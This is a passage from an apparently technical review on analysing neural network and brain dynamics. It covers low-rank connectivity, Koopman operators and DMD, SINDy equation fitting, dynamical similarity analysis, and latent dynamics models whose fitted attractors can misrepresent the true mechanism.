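The dimension of activity can also mislead because a network with low-rank connectivity can have high-dimensional activity. Low-rank connectivity confines activity to a few dimensions when a network receives no external input, but most networks receive input. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, show that when there is external input, strong low-rank connections can suppress activity along their own directions.

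Their simplest example is the linear network dz/dt = −z + Wz + x, where x is the input and W is a weak random matrix plus a strong rank-one part, cuuᵀ, with u a unit vector and c = −10. When the input changes slowly, the activity z stays close to (I − W)⁻¹x. Ignoring the random weights, the network shrinks an input along u to 1/(1 − c) = 1/11 of its size and leaves an input perpendicular to u unchanged. With a high-dimensional input, activity along u had less than 1/132 of the variance of activity along a random direction. All the other directions remained active, so the network's activity was high-dimensional even though its wiring was nearly rank-one.

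Wan and Rosenbaum derive this result for networks that settle at a stable fixed point without input and receive input weak enough to keep them near it. The result also requires the directions from which the low-rank connections collect activity to overlap with those into which they send it. Suppose the rank-one part is instead 10uvᵀ, with v of length 1 and perpendicular to u. Again ignoring the random weights, (I − W)⁻¹ is I + 10uvᵀ, because the connections collect activity only along v and send it only along u. If the input has variance 1 in every direction, activity along u has variance 1 + 10² = 101. Rank-one connections of the same strength can therefore produce either the weakest or the strongest direction of activity.

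Overlap of this kind arises when neurons fall into populations with different average connection strengths, such as the excitatory and inhibitory neurons of the cortex. Their connections suppress input that is constant within each population. Principal component analysis would rank the direction of this input last, although the wiring controls it more tightly than any other.

### Whether a computation uses the extra dimensions

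Principal components with little variance can be essential to a computation. In the four-point example with ε = 0.5, the first two axes hold 89% of the variance, but the third carries all the information about exclusive-or that a linear readout can use. A plot of the first two components would show a square and omit this information.

A dimension can also contain information that the network does not use. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as large or small. Linear decoders applied to its last hidden layer could recover all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups, with an average accuracy of 0.96, though the network's outputs depended on only two of these splits. Only those two also passed the cross-condition test.

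Recordings show the same gap between available and used information. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* analyses 17,631 to 21,469 visual neurons in each of five mice and reports that information about a slight change in orientation grows without limit as the number of neurons increases. The mice were watching passively, so the result concerns only what an ideal readout could extract.

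To find out whether a computation uses a dimension, researchers have to change the activity along it or test whether a downstream readout responds to it. In an artificial network, they can remove the activity along chosen directions at every step as the network runs, then compare the damage with that from removing random directions of equal variance. Checking only the output weights isn't enough, because the activity also feeds back through the recurrent connections. In Sussillo and Abbott's four-sine network, for example, components that added little to the output may still have helped keep the wave stable.

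Experimenters studying a brain rarely know the downstream weights and usually cannot alter one pattern of activity without disturbing others. Error trials are a partial substitute. They show whether a dimension weakens when behaviour fails, but not whether restoring the dimension would restore the behaviour.

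## Koopman operators and sparse equation fitting

Testing whether a network uses some dimension of its activity requires a model that predicts what a change along that dimension will do. Linearising around a fixed point gives such a model, but only near that point, and chaotic activity stays well away from fixed points. Researchers can instead fit a model across the whole region the activity visits. Koopman methods search for functions of the state that evolve linearly, while sparse equation fitting searches for a short nonlinear equation in the state itself.

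### Functions that evolve linearly

An observable is a function g that assigns a number to every state, such as one unit's activation or its square. If F moves the state forward by one time step, the Koopman operator K replaces g with the function that gives g's value one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even if F is not, because the later value of g + h is the later value of g plus the later value of h. Bernard Koopman introduced this idea in 1931. The drawback is that K acts on a space of functions, which has infinitely many dimensions.

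Sometimes a few functions are enough. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, build a family of such cases, of which the simplest is

dx₁/dt = mx₁
dx₂/dt = k(x₂ − x₁²)

The only nonlinear term is x₁², which we can treat as a third variable, y. By the chain rule, dy/dt = 2x₁(dx₁/dt) = 2my. The three variables (x₁, x₂, y) therefore follow a linear equation exactly, everywhere in the plane, and its matrix has the rows (m, 0, 0), (0, k, −k) and (0, 0, 2m).

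For m = −0.1, k = −1 and the starting point (1, 0), linearising at the origin predicts that x₂ stays at zero, because it drops the squared term. The three-variable system gives the correct solution, x₂ = 1.25(e^(−0.2t) − e^(−t)), which rises to about 0.67 before it decays.

An eigenfunction is an observable that K multiplies by a constant, so it grows, shrinks or oscillates at a fixed rate. Here x₁ changes at the rate m, x₁² at 2m, and x₂ − 1.25x₁² at k. The Jacobian at the origin has only the eigenvalues m and k. The extra rate, 2m, appears because the product of two eigenfunctions is an eigenfunction whose rate is the sum of theirs.

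The example works because the derivative of each of the three functions is a combination of the same three. The space they span is called an invariant subspace. For the system dx/dt = x − x³, a finite list of powers starting with x is never enough, because the derivative of x contains x³, the derivative of x³ contains x⁵, and so on. One can then only project the operator onto a chosen finite set of functions, as *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) describes, and lose whatever falls outside the set.

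### Fitting the matrix to data

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates a linear rule from recorded states. The states at times 1 to T − 1 form the columns of a matrix X, and the states one step later form the columns of X′. The algorithm finds the matrix A that minimises the squared error of X′ ≈ AX, and the eigenvalues of A give the growth rates and frequencies of the patterns in the recording. DMD uses only the measured variables as observables, so it would miss the role of x₁² in the example.

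Extended DMD first replaces each state with the values of a chosen dictionary of functions. A dictionary containing x₁, x₂ and x₁² would recover the exact rule. Brunton and colleagues call the choice of functions an open problem, which researchers often approach by trial and error. *Learning Koopman Invariant Subspaces for Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2017) learns the functions from data instead. Besides good linear prediction, the training must ensure that one can recover the state from the functions' values, because a constant function is perfectly predictable but useless.

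Each column of X can also include earlier measurements, called delays, alongside the latest ones. Takens proved that enough delays generally reconstruct the full state up to a smooth deformation, even if the recording covers only part of the system.

### Chaos has no finite set of modes

Koopman methods have particular trouble with chaos that is mixing, meaning that any observable eventually loses all correlation with its past values. On an attractor, an eigenfunction with a finite average size can't grow or decay, so it must be constant or oscillate forever at one frequency. Such an oscillation never loses its correlation with the past, so a mixing system has no eigenfunctions except constants. Its activity instead contains a continuous range of frequencies, called a continuous spectrum. *Time-Delay Observables for Koopman* (2018) explains that a sum over eigenfunctions describes the dynamics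 only when the spectrum consists entirely of eigenvalues, and that otherwise an integral over frequencies is needed. The chaotic 1988 network probably needs the integral, because in mean-field theory the autocorrelation of its units decays to zero.

A fitted matrix can have the wrong eigenvalues even for a simple chaotic rule, such as doubling a number x between 0 and 1 and dropping the integer part. Each step doubles the frequency of a cosine, so cos(2πx) becomes cos(4πx), then cos(8πx), and so on. If the dictionary contains the cosines with frequencies 1 to 8, the fitted matrix sends the cosine with frequency 1 to the one with frequency 2, then 4, then 8, and then to zero, because frequency 16 is not in the dictionary. Every eigenvalue of this matrix is zero, although zero is not an eigenvalue of the true operator. Extending the dictionary to frequency 1,000 gives the same spurious eigenvalue.

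A residual check can detect a false eigenfunction. For a candidate eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue λ, the check divides the average of |φ(next state) − λφ(state)|² by the average of |φ(state)|². This ratio is zero for a true eigenfunction. For the cosine of frequency 8 with λ = 0, it is 1, so the error is as large as the function itself.

The matrix also predicts that every cosine vanishes within four steps, but the real ones keep their full size forever. Linear models of chaotic recordings tend to fail in the same way, as their forecasts shrink to the average while the activity continues. Adding noise keeps the model active, but Clark's equivalent linear network shows that such noise need not exist in the real system. *Rigged Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024) computes generalised eigenfunctions rather than ordinary modes, so it can represent a continuous spectrum.

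### Several attractors

A network that stores memories at separate fixed points raises a different problem. Brunton and colleagues state that no finite linear system can contain the state of a system with several fixed points, because a linear system has only one. If it had two, every point on the line between them would also be fixed. This argument has a gap, because the functions map the states onto a curved surface in a larger space, and the points on that line need not lie on the surface. *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (2023) cites a smooth system that has two isolated fixed points and still has an exact, one-to-one linear form. It then proves that if the functions are continuous, no such form exists for systems that meet certain further conditions.

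If a state space is connected and every trajectory converges to one of finitely many fixed points, then no finite set of continuous functions that evolve exactly linearly can distinguish those fixed points. Along each trajectory, the values of the functions converge, and because they evolve linearly, their limit depends continuously on the starting point. The limit can take only finitely many values, and a continuous function with finitely many values on a connected space is constant. The functions therefore have the same values at every fixed point. If Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network always settles at one of finitely many fixed points when undisturbed, no such set of functions can distinguish its eight memories.

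The obstacle disappears if the eigenfunction only has to be defined on part of the state space. For dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at −1 and 1, the function φ(x) = x/√(1 − x²) satisfies dφ/dt = φ exactly between them. It becomes infinite at both attractors and is zero at x = 0, the boundary between states that go to −1 and states that go to 1. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) trains deep networks to find eigenfunctions that locate such boundaries. We learn more about a decision from these boundaries than from a list of decay rates.

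### Fitting a short equation

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) keeps the nonlinear equation and tries to make it short. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, assume that only a few terms matter in each equation. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Record the state over time, and measure or estimate its derivatives.
2. Calculate a library of candidate terms, such as x, y, xy and x², at every recorded time.
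3. Fit each derivative as a weighted sum of the candidates by least squares.
4. Set every coefficient smaller than a cutoff to zero, refit the rest, and repeat until the list of terms stops changing.

If the true equation is dx/dt = −2x, for example, the first fit might give −1.96x + 0.05x² − 0.02x³. A cutoff of 0.1 removes the last two terms, so the second fit estimates only one coefficient. Testing several cutoffs on held-out data shows how many terms the equation needs.

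The standard demonstration uses the Lorenz system:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz sampled 100 time units at intervals of 0.001 and used a library of polynomials up to the fifth degree. Excluding the constant, the library has 55 candidate terms for each of the three equations, or 165 coefficients in total, of which only seven should be non-zero. SINDy identified the right seven and estimated them to within 0.03%. It still identified the right terms with considerable noise in the derivatives, but included wrong ones at higher noise levels.

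Even these equations cannot predict a trajectory for long. The largest Lyapunov exponent of the Lorenz system is about 0.9, so an error of 0.03% grows to the size of the signal in roughly nine time units. *Interface Fluctuations in a Turbulent Binary Fluid using Data-Driven Methods* (2026) repeated the test with 11,000 training points and again recovered the equations and the attractor but not the exact path. A chaotic model should therefore be judged by its equations and attractor rather than by long forecasts.

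SINDy depends on accurate derivatives. If each measurement has noise of standard deviation 0.01 and the time step is 0.001, the usual central difference estimate of the derivative has an error of about 7. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz smooth the derivatives to reduce this error. When they applied the method to noisy data from a model of a limit cycle, it selected the right terms, but the cubic coefficients were off by almost 8%.

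The library also grows quickly with the number of variables. For n variables there are n(n + 1)/2 quadratic terms, which is 6 for three variables and 500,500 for 1,000. Each variable has its own equation, so the number of quadratic coefficients rises from 18 to about 500 million. With 1,000 variables, cubic terms would add about 167 million more candidates to every equation.

Knowing the right functions makes the library much smaller. For a rate network of 1,000 units, the library needs only the activations and their hyperbolic tangents, which is 2,000 terms. But if every unit connects to every other, each equation uses about half of these terms, so it isn't sparse. The fit would also only recover the network's weights, which anyone studying an artificial network already has. SINDy is useful for such a network only if it finds a short equation in far fewer variables.

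*Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) finds those variables by training a neural network to compress the data while SINDy fits equations to the compressed variables. Given high-dimensional data generated from the Lorenz system, the method recovered the correct pattern of terms. But that data had three underlying variables by construction, whereas the dimension of a chaotic random network's attractor grows with N.

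### A linear model of trained networks

Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, applied a form of DMD to the hidden states of trained networks. The first network, a gated recurrent network with 256 hidden units, classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 87% test accuracy. They expressed its hidden states in principal components and fitted a single matrix that advances them from one word to the next.

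Four eigenvalues had magnitudes above 0.99. A pattern with the smallest of these magnitudes, 0.9942, takes about 800 steps to shrink to 1% of its initial size, so all four patterns can persist through almost any review. Naiman and Azencot conclude that one pair of patterns tracks positive words and the other negative words. In their plots, the second pair responds to "mess" and "muddled", and another eigenvector responds to phrases such as "not bad". An earlier analysis had found a single line attractor in networks trained on this task, so the Koopman analysis divides the same memory more finely.

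The linear model gave the same answer as the network for more than 99% of the test reviews. For a second network, which reconstructs heartbeats to detect abnormal ones, the agreement was above 97%. Each prediction starts from the network's true state one step earlier, so errors can't accumulate, which makes high agreement easier to reach. A model that predicted no change might also agree on most reviews, since one more word rarely changes the answer. The average squared error in the hidden state was 9.5% of the state's squared size for the reviews (about 31% in terms of distance) and 0.56% for the heartbeats.

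The fitted matrix also doesn't account for the input words. Suppose a system follows v(t+1) = 0.5v(t) + s(t), where s is the input. Regressing v on its previous value gives the correct coefficient, 0.5, if successive inputs are uncorrelated, but (0.5 + 0.9)/(1 + 0.45), or about 0.97, if their correlation is 0.9. The system's memory then seems to last far longer, although the system hasn't changed. Reviews tend to stay positive or negative from one sentence to the next, so part of the long memory that Naiman and Azencot measured could come from the text rather than the network.

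### Comparing the dynamics of two networks

A fitted matrix can also serve to compare networks. Geometric comparisons ask whether the states of two networks form similar shapes, but networks can trace similar shapes under different rules. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced in 2023, compares the rules. It fits a DMD model with delays to each network and calculates

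d = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units on the three-bit flip-flop task, using four architectures and two activation functions. A classifier could identify a network's architecture from geometric distances, but performed close to chance with DSA distances, as it should if all the networks use the same arrangement of fixed points, which earlier work had found. To check that DSA can detect real differences, they compared three models of decision-making, one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable point, and chose inputs that made their average trajectories indistinguishable. DSA separated the three almost perfectly by using the noise on individual trials. They also found that bending a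 ring attractor changed the DSA distance by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to π, while cutting the ring open changed it by nearly π/2.

Other researchers soon began using the method. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) used it to map the different solutions that trained networks found, and *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) applied it to networks as they learned. The method's speed limits its use in practice. A single comparison took Ostrow and colleagues at least 30 seconds on a graphics processor, and at 30 seconds each, comparing all 28,680 pairs of 240 networks would take about ten days. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) addresses this problem.

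DSA also ignores inputs, so two identical networks can look different if their inputs differ, as in the example with 0.5 and 0.97. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *InputDSA*, describe an extension that separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of its input. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) shows how this works for reservoirs that serve as memory for reinforcement learning agents. It fits V(t+1) = AV(t) + Bs(t), with V as the reservoir state and s as the agent's latest observation, action and reward. It then compares the patterns B, AB, A²B and so on that an input leaves behind, and splits the distance into one part for A and another for B. (State-space language models are linear in their hidden state by design, so they don't need a fitted approximation of this kind.)

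Ostrow and colleagues present DSA as a measure of how far two systems are from being conjugate. Two systems are conjugate if relabelling the states of one turns its rule into the rule of the other. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) raises a more basic objection by showing that the DSA distance can be too large or too small.

Ostrow and colleagues' distance can separate conjugate systems because it allows only rotations, and a change of coordinates need not be a rotation. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5) and the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5) have the same eigenvalues, and a change of coordinates turns one into the other. But a rotation preserves the sum of squared entries, which is 1.06 for the first matrix and 2.06 for the second, so the distance between them is at least √2.06 − √1.06, or about 0.41. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that one could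 allow any invertible change of coordinates, but the distance would then no longer obey the usual rules for distances. Allowing only rotations does preserve some information, since the second matrix can briefly amplify a disturbance before it decays and the first cannot.

DSA can also fail to separate systems that are not conjugate. For example, shifting endless random sequences by one place defines one system if the sequences use two symbols and another if they use three. Both systems have continuous spectra, and their Koopman operators are identical up to a generalised rotation. But the two-symbol system has two states that never change, the constant sequences, while the three-symbol system has three, so no relabelling of states can match them. Their entropy rates also differ, at ln 2 and ln 3 per step. Matching Koopman operators are therefore weakest as evidence of conjugacy when the dynamics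 are most chaotic.

Godara and colleagues propose searching only over matrices that come from an actual relabelling. They tested this on ten versions of the logistic map, a one-variable system whose behaviour ranges from a single fixed point to chaos. When they described the same maps with two different dictionaries, the new distances correlated at 0.977 with the reference distances, compared with 0.671 for DSA. In a test with delays, which is closer to how researchers normally use DSA, DSA gave normalised distances of 0.5 to 0.8 for conjugate pairs, while the new method stayed below about 0.08. The new method had an advantage because they gave it a family of relabellings that included the true one, and nobody has such a family for two trained networks with hundreds of units.

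Conjugacy may not be the right standard either. The rules x → 0.5x and x → 0.8x are conjugate, because relabelling each positive x as x^0.32 (and mirroring this for negative x) turns the first into the second. Yet a memory that halves at every step could fail a task that a memory retaining 80% at every step solves.

### From prediction to explanation

The linear predictor in the three-variable example is also an explanation, because it has few variables, each with a clear meaning, and predicts what happens from any starting point. The linear models in DSA have many variables, which lack clear meanings. For each 50-unit flip-flop network, Ostrow and colleagues fitted a model with 100 variables, each a mixture of activity at up to 75 delays. Such a model is a reasonable basis for measuring similarity, but Sussillo and Barak's description in terms of eight memories and the saddles between them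 is much easier to follow. Naiman and Azencot come closer to an explanation, because they connect individual eigenvectors to words. Establishing that the eigenvector for "not bad" does what they propose would require removing its component while the network processes text and checking whether the network then misclassifies negated phrases.

A short equation can predict recorded activity accurately and still omit a variable that matters. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz demonstrated this with a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, which settles into a regular oscillation. They reduced 292,500 variables to three: x and y for the oscillation, and z for a shift in the average flow. With data that included the approach to the oscillation, SINDy produced equations with quadratic terms such as xz, as the physics requires. Without that data, it produced a model in x and y alone, with cubic terms. Once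 the flow has settled, the two models agree because z equals x² + y², and substituting this into xz gives cubic terms. Distinguishing them requires disturbing z, which the cubic model predicts will have no effect because it does not include z. The same ambiguity arises in models with fitted hidden variables. An experimenter recording from a brain may be unable to create such a disturbance, but a researcher can start an artificial network from a state that it never visits during the task and check whether the fitted equation still predicts its activity.

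## Low-dimensional models that fit the data but get the mechanism wrong

A researcher recording from a brain usually doesn't know which few variables to write an equation for. A latent dynamics model estimates both the variables and the equation for how they change over time. It assumes that a few hidden, or latent, variables drive all the recorded neurons, and researchers train it to reproduce the recordings. They then often look for fixed points and line attractors in the model as if it were the brain circuit. This is justified only if a model that fits well also has the right mechanism, and simulations show that it often doesn't.

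### How a latent dynamics model is fitted

A typical model has three parts. An encoder reads the spike counts from one trial and estimates the latent state z at the start of that trial. A dynamics network then moves the state forward in time. At each moment, a readout converts the state into a firing rate for every neuron, for example with

rates = exp(Wz + b)

where W and b are fitted and the exponential keeps the rates positive. Training adjusts all three parts together to make the recorded spike counts as probable as possible.

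LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems) is a widely used model of this kind that models dynamics with a recurrent network. It also infers inputs that arrive during the trial, as Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022) explain in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*. Adjustable penalties control how much of the activity LFADS attributes to these inputs and how much to its internal dynamics. The network's activity passes through a narrow layer before the readout, so LFADS can describe a recording with a few factors even if its dynamics have many more dimensions.

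*Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022) presents Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories (LINT). LINT fits a rate network with one unit per recorded neuron and no separate encoder, and forces the weight matrix to have low rank. With rank one, the weight from neuron j to neuron i is mᵢnⱼ/N. The vector n determines how the network combines the firing rates into one latent variable, and m determines how that variable affects each neuron. Training minimises the squared difference between the model's firing rates and the recorded ones.

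Valente and colleagues tested LINT on simulated low-rank networks of 512 units, each trained on one of four tasks. The fitted trajectories had an R² of at least 0.91, but the correlations between the fitted and true weights were only 0.39 to 0.57. Much of this mismatch comes from the parts of n that are perpendicular to m and to the input weights, which don't affect the dynamics. With those parts removed, the correlation was at least 0.93 for three tasks but only 0.63 for the fourth, even though its trajectories fit best (R² = 0.98).

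### One trajectory, two mechanisms

Suppose that a recorded variable follows x(t) = cos t. A leaky unit can produce this rhythm by copying it from an input:

dx/dt = −x + u(t), with u(t) = cos t − sin t and x(0) = 1

A system with a second, unrecorded variable y can produce the same rhythm without any input. Let the point (x, y) rotate around the origin at one radian per unit of time, while its distance r from the origin follows dr/dt = r(1 − r²). The circle r = 1 is a stable limit cycle, and a state that starts at (1, 0) also gives x = cos t. If we don't know the input, we cannot use recordings of undisturbed activity, however long, to distinguish the two systems.

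A disturbance can distinguish the input-driven system from the self-sustaining one. At t = π/2, x is zero in both systems, and y is 1 in the self-sustaining one. Suppose 1 is added to x at that moment. In the input-driven system, the extra activity falls below 1% of its initial size within five units of time, and the rhythm continues on its old schedule. In the self-sustaining system, the push moves the state to (1, 1), which is an eighth of a turn behind. The state returns to the circle but stays that far behind permanently.

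This ambiguity arises whenever LFADS divides activity between inputs and internal dynamics. If both explanations fit equally well, its penalties determine the division. Ambiguity about the latent axes is less serious, because rotating, stretching or shifting them changes neither the predictions nor the number and stability of the fixed points if the rule and the readout are adjusted to match.

### False attractors from partial recordings

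Unrecorded neurons act as unknown inputs to the recorded ones. The smallest example has two linear units that receive independent white noise of equal strength:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ + noise
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + noise

The second unit drives the first, and nothing returns, so neither unit can sustain its own activity. Now suppose that we record only x₁ and fit the model dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ax₁ + noise. With unlimited data, regression gives

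a = 10⟨x₁x₂⟩ / ⟨x₁²⟩

For noise of unit strength, ⟨x₁x₂⟩ is 2.5 and ⟨x₁²⟩ is 25.5, so a is about 0.98. A disturbance in the fitted model decays with a time constant of 1/(1 − a), which is 51 times that of a real unit, so the model has a long memory that the circuit lacks. The regression wrongly attributes the drive from x₂ to self-excitation in x₁, just as correlated words in film reviews can look like a network's own memory.

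Qian and colleagues derive the general form of this estimate for linear networks with any number of recorded units. In their simulations, a "teacher" network generates activity, and they train a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a recorded fraction of the teacher's units. The conditions are favourable, since the student has the same kind of units as the teacher and the input is either known or white noise.

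Qian and colleagues began with two circuits that add up an input over time, a line attractor and a feedforward chain. In the line attractor, a pattern of activity excites itself just enough to cancel its own leak. In the feedforward chain, each pattern passes the signal to the next, so the memory lasts only as long as the signal takes to reach the end. Each pattern can involve many neurons, so the chain need not be obvious in a recording. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five latent variables.

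Both models fitted the recordings very well, and both looked like line attractors. Earlier studies had scored such models by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their two longest time constants, and took a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next one. The chain itself had no such slow direction. A chain can hold a memory for roughly as many time constants as it has steps, so five latent variables cannot form a long enough chain. The model can only produce a long memory by making one variable decay very slowly.

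For linear networks, the error depends on the teacher's wiring. If the weights are symmetric, the student cannot acquire a longer time constant than the teacher has, and it recovers a nearly perfect line attractor even from a small fraction of the units. If the teacher is a chain, the student approaches a line attractor as the chain grows longer and the number of recorded units stays fixed. Qian and colleagues also recorded 5% of the units in low-rank teachers that had no slow directions. The student acquired a false line attractor when the teacher had rank two and a false plane attractor when it had rank three, yet it reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly in both cases.

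Nonlinear students can acquire other false attractors. The fitted feedback can be strong enough to destabilise the silent state, and some students developed limit cycles or stable fixed points that their teachers lacked. Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods, including FORCE and backpropagation through time, and all of them produced the wrong attractor structure from recordings of 5% or 10% of the units. Adding hidden units to the student to represent the unrecorded neurons did not fix the problem.

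A line attractor in a fitted model is therefore weak evidence for one in the brain, because a model fitted to a chain can also have one. Not finding one would be more informative, since the linear theory predicts that a student will recover a real line attractor. Researchers also often choose the smallest number of latent variables that explains enough variance. For these two integrators, that would be at most two, which is too few for a long chain.

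Valente and colleagues found that rank-one networks could reproduce the activity of a trained network well when fitted to as little as 1% of its units. This is consistent with the results of Qian and colleagues, whose student networks also reproduced the activity. Recording more neurons should still help. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) calculates that latent dynamics reconstructed from a very sparse sample can vary widely around the true dynamics, even if the researcher knows the true equations.

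### Tests on systems with known dynamics

*Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) describes the Neural Latents Benchmark as a foundational effort to standardise comparisons. The benchmark scores models on held-out recordings. Nobody knows the true dynamics behind those recordings, so researchers use simulated data to test whether a model has recovered the right dynamics.

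Versteeg and colleagues simulated the spikes of ten neurons driven by the Arneodo system, which has three variables and is mildly chaotic. They modeled the dynamics with gated recurrent networks, whose units are the latent variables, and with neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), which use a separate network to calculate how fast the latent state changes. A neural ODE with three latent variables predicted the firing rates about as well as a gated network with ten.

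To detect invented dynamics, they measured how much of the variance in the fitted latent states a linear function of the true states, plus a constant, could explain. This "state R²" was 0.94 for the neural ODE with three variables. The highest value for a gated network was 0.69, for one with 50 variables, so by this measure nearly a third of that network's variance had no counterpart in the system that generated the data. Adding units to make a gated network more flexible also adds latent dimensions, while a neural ODE can become more flexible without gaining any.

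The fitted fixed points were only partly reliable. Those in large gated networks had many attracting directions that the true ones lacked. All the models, including the neural ODEs, missed a fixed point of the Rössler system that lies far from its trajectories, because the data did not cover that region. Predictive accuracy also did not identify the right number of latent variables. On data from the Lorenz system, neural ODEs with five or ten variables predicted the spikes much better than one with the correct three.

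Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) collected simulated datasets and measures of model quality in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*. The latest version, *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, is from October 2026. In *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, Duran Urriago (2025) tested the measures on networks that perform a decision task. State R² was reliable for low-dimensional models. Fitted models could match the networks' activity without preserving the networks' characteristic timescales.

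A model might even recover the hidden states without recovering the rule that governs them. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley: State Recovery Does Not Certify Mechanism* (2026) tests models on data from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of how a neuron fires. Adding data on electrical current made the fits vary less but did not show that they had recovered the dynamics. So agreement among fitted models is not enough to show that they are right.

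### The same behaviour from different dynamics

Even a recording of every neuron can fail to identify the mechanism if the recording stops at the end of the trial. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks to remember a cue through a delay and then give the matching response. They found two memory mechanisms, one using slow points and the other using a limit cycle.

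The difference is clearest in a simpler task, where a network of 100 units must keep its output at zero during a delay and then switch it on. The weights have rank two, so a two-dimensional plot shows all the latent dynamics. In some networks, the state creeps along a line of slow points and later settles at a fixed point. In others, it travels around a limit cycle and reaches the region that produces a response just as the delay ends. Both kinds perform equally well during the trial, but afterwards the limit-cycle network repeats the whole sequence, while the other stays at its fixed point.

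High learning rates tended to produce limit cycles, and low ones could produce slow points. One network formed slow points early in training but later replaced them with a limit cycle. A simple model of a slow point, dx/dt = x² + r with small positive r, helps explain why the learning rate matters. The state takes time T ≈ π/√r to pass through the slow region near zero, so a small change in r changes T by about T³/(2π²) times as much. Doubling the delay therefore makes the timing eight times as sensitive to r, and a large training step can easily overshoot. Kurtkaya and colleagues calculate that the highest usable learning rate for slow points falls as the fourth to fifth power of the delay, or by a factor of 16 to 32 when the delay doubles.

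Small details of the task also affect the mechanism a network learns. Adding a 30-millisecond period after the response made limit cycles much more common, although the networks performed about equally well with and without it. An experimenter could easily make such a change for practical reasons. Similar behavior is therefore weak evidence that a trained network and an animal share a mechanism.

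### Choosing dimensions by variance or by function

Choosing dimensions by their variance is another risk. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022), Krause, Cook and colleagues studied this problem in the weights of trained networks with 100 units. In a network that integrates one of two signals depending on context, fewer than ten dimensions held over 95% of the variance in activity. But the researchers had to rebuild the weight matrix from its 88 highest-variance directions to restore the original performance.

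Performance didn't improve steadily as directions were added. With 60 directions, the network answered correctly in the two conditions examined, but with 61 it gave the same answer in both. The 61st direction changed the motion only slightly, but it did so near the start of the trial, where a small deflection could send the state towards the wrong answer.

Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by how much removing them changes the motion. Let r be the firing rates at some state and W the weight matrix. Removing a direction a, of length 1, gives the matrix

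Ŵ = W − aaᵀW

and changes the next step by an amount proportional to |aᵀWr|. This change is largest when a points along Wr, the recurrent input at that state. They repeated the calculation at more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories, weighted each direction by its effect, and extracted the principal directions, which they call "operative dimensions". Fifteen were enough for the integration task, compared with 88 high-variance directions. For a network that generates sine waves, the numbers were 29 and 86.

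The effect is largest along Wr, so this method still ranks directions by size, but by the size of the input that the network generates during the task rather than the size of the weights. The integration network needed more operative dimensions than the number required to capture 95% of the variance in its activity, so a latent model that stops at 95% could omit dimensions that the computation needs.

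Operative dimensions depend on the states the researcher samples. Dimensions computed at random states worked much worse, and those computed from trials in one context worked poorly in the other. A model fitted to one condition may therefore omit part of the mechanism needed in another. The method requires the network's weights, so it is easier to apply to an artificial network than to a brain.

### Testing a fitted mechanism

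Perturbing the activity can distinguish a line attractor from a feedforward chain, but the result depends on which activity pattern is perturbed. A perturbation along a line attractor persists. In a chain, a perturbation of the last pattern fades within about one time constant, while a perturbation of an early pattern travels along the chain and can affect the output for much longer. Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target the stimulation to tell the two mechanisms apart.

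O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues used light to disturb activity in the motor cortex of monkeys. Fitted models with unconstrained weights did not readily predict the response, but models with low-rank weights captured the activity's fast return to a low-dimensional subspace. Vinograd and colleagues have begun similar tests of a proposed line attractor in the hypothalamus.

Valente and colleagues tested LINT's predictions by silencing units in an artificial network trained on the context task. The fitted rank-one model contained two groups of units, and silencing either group impaired performance in only one context. Silencing the same units in the original network had the same effect. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the model was fitted with access to every unit. They also fitted rank-one models to recordings from two monkeys, and these explained 66% and 57% of the variance in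 conditions left out of the fit. In the model of the first monkey, silencing 570 of the 727 neurons barely affected performance, a prediction that still needs to be tested in the monkey's brain.

Researchers can also fit models to data that include disturbances, such as stimulation. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, stimulation data determine the latent dynamics up to rotating, stretching and shifting the axes. One condition is that different latent states always produce different noise-free activity. This condition can fail when some channels are missing.

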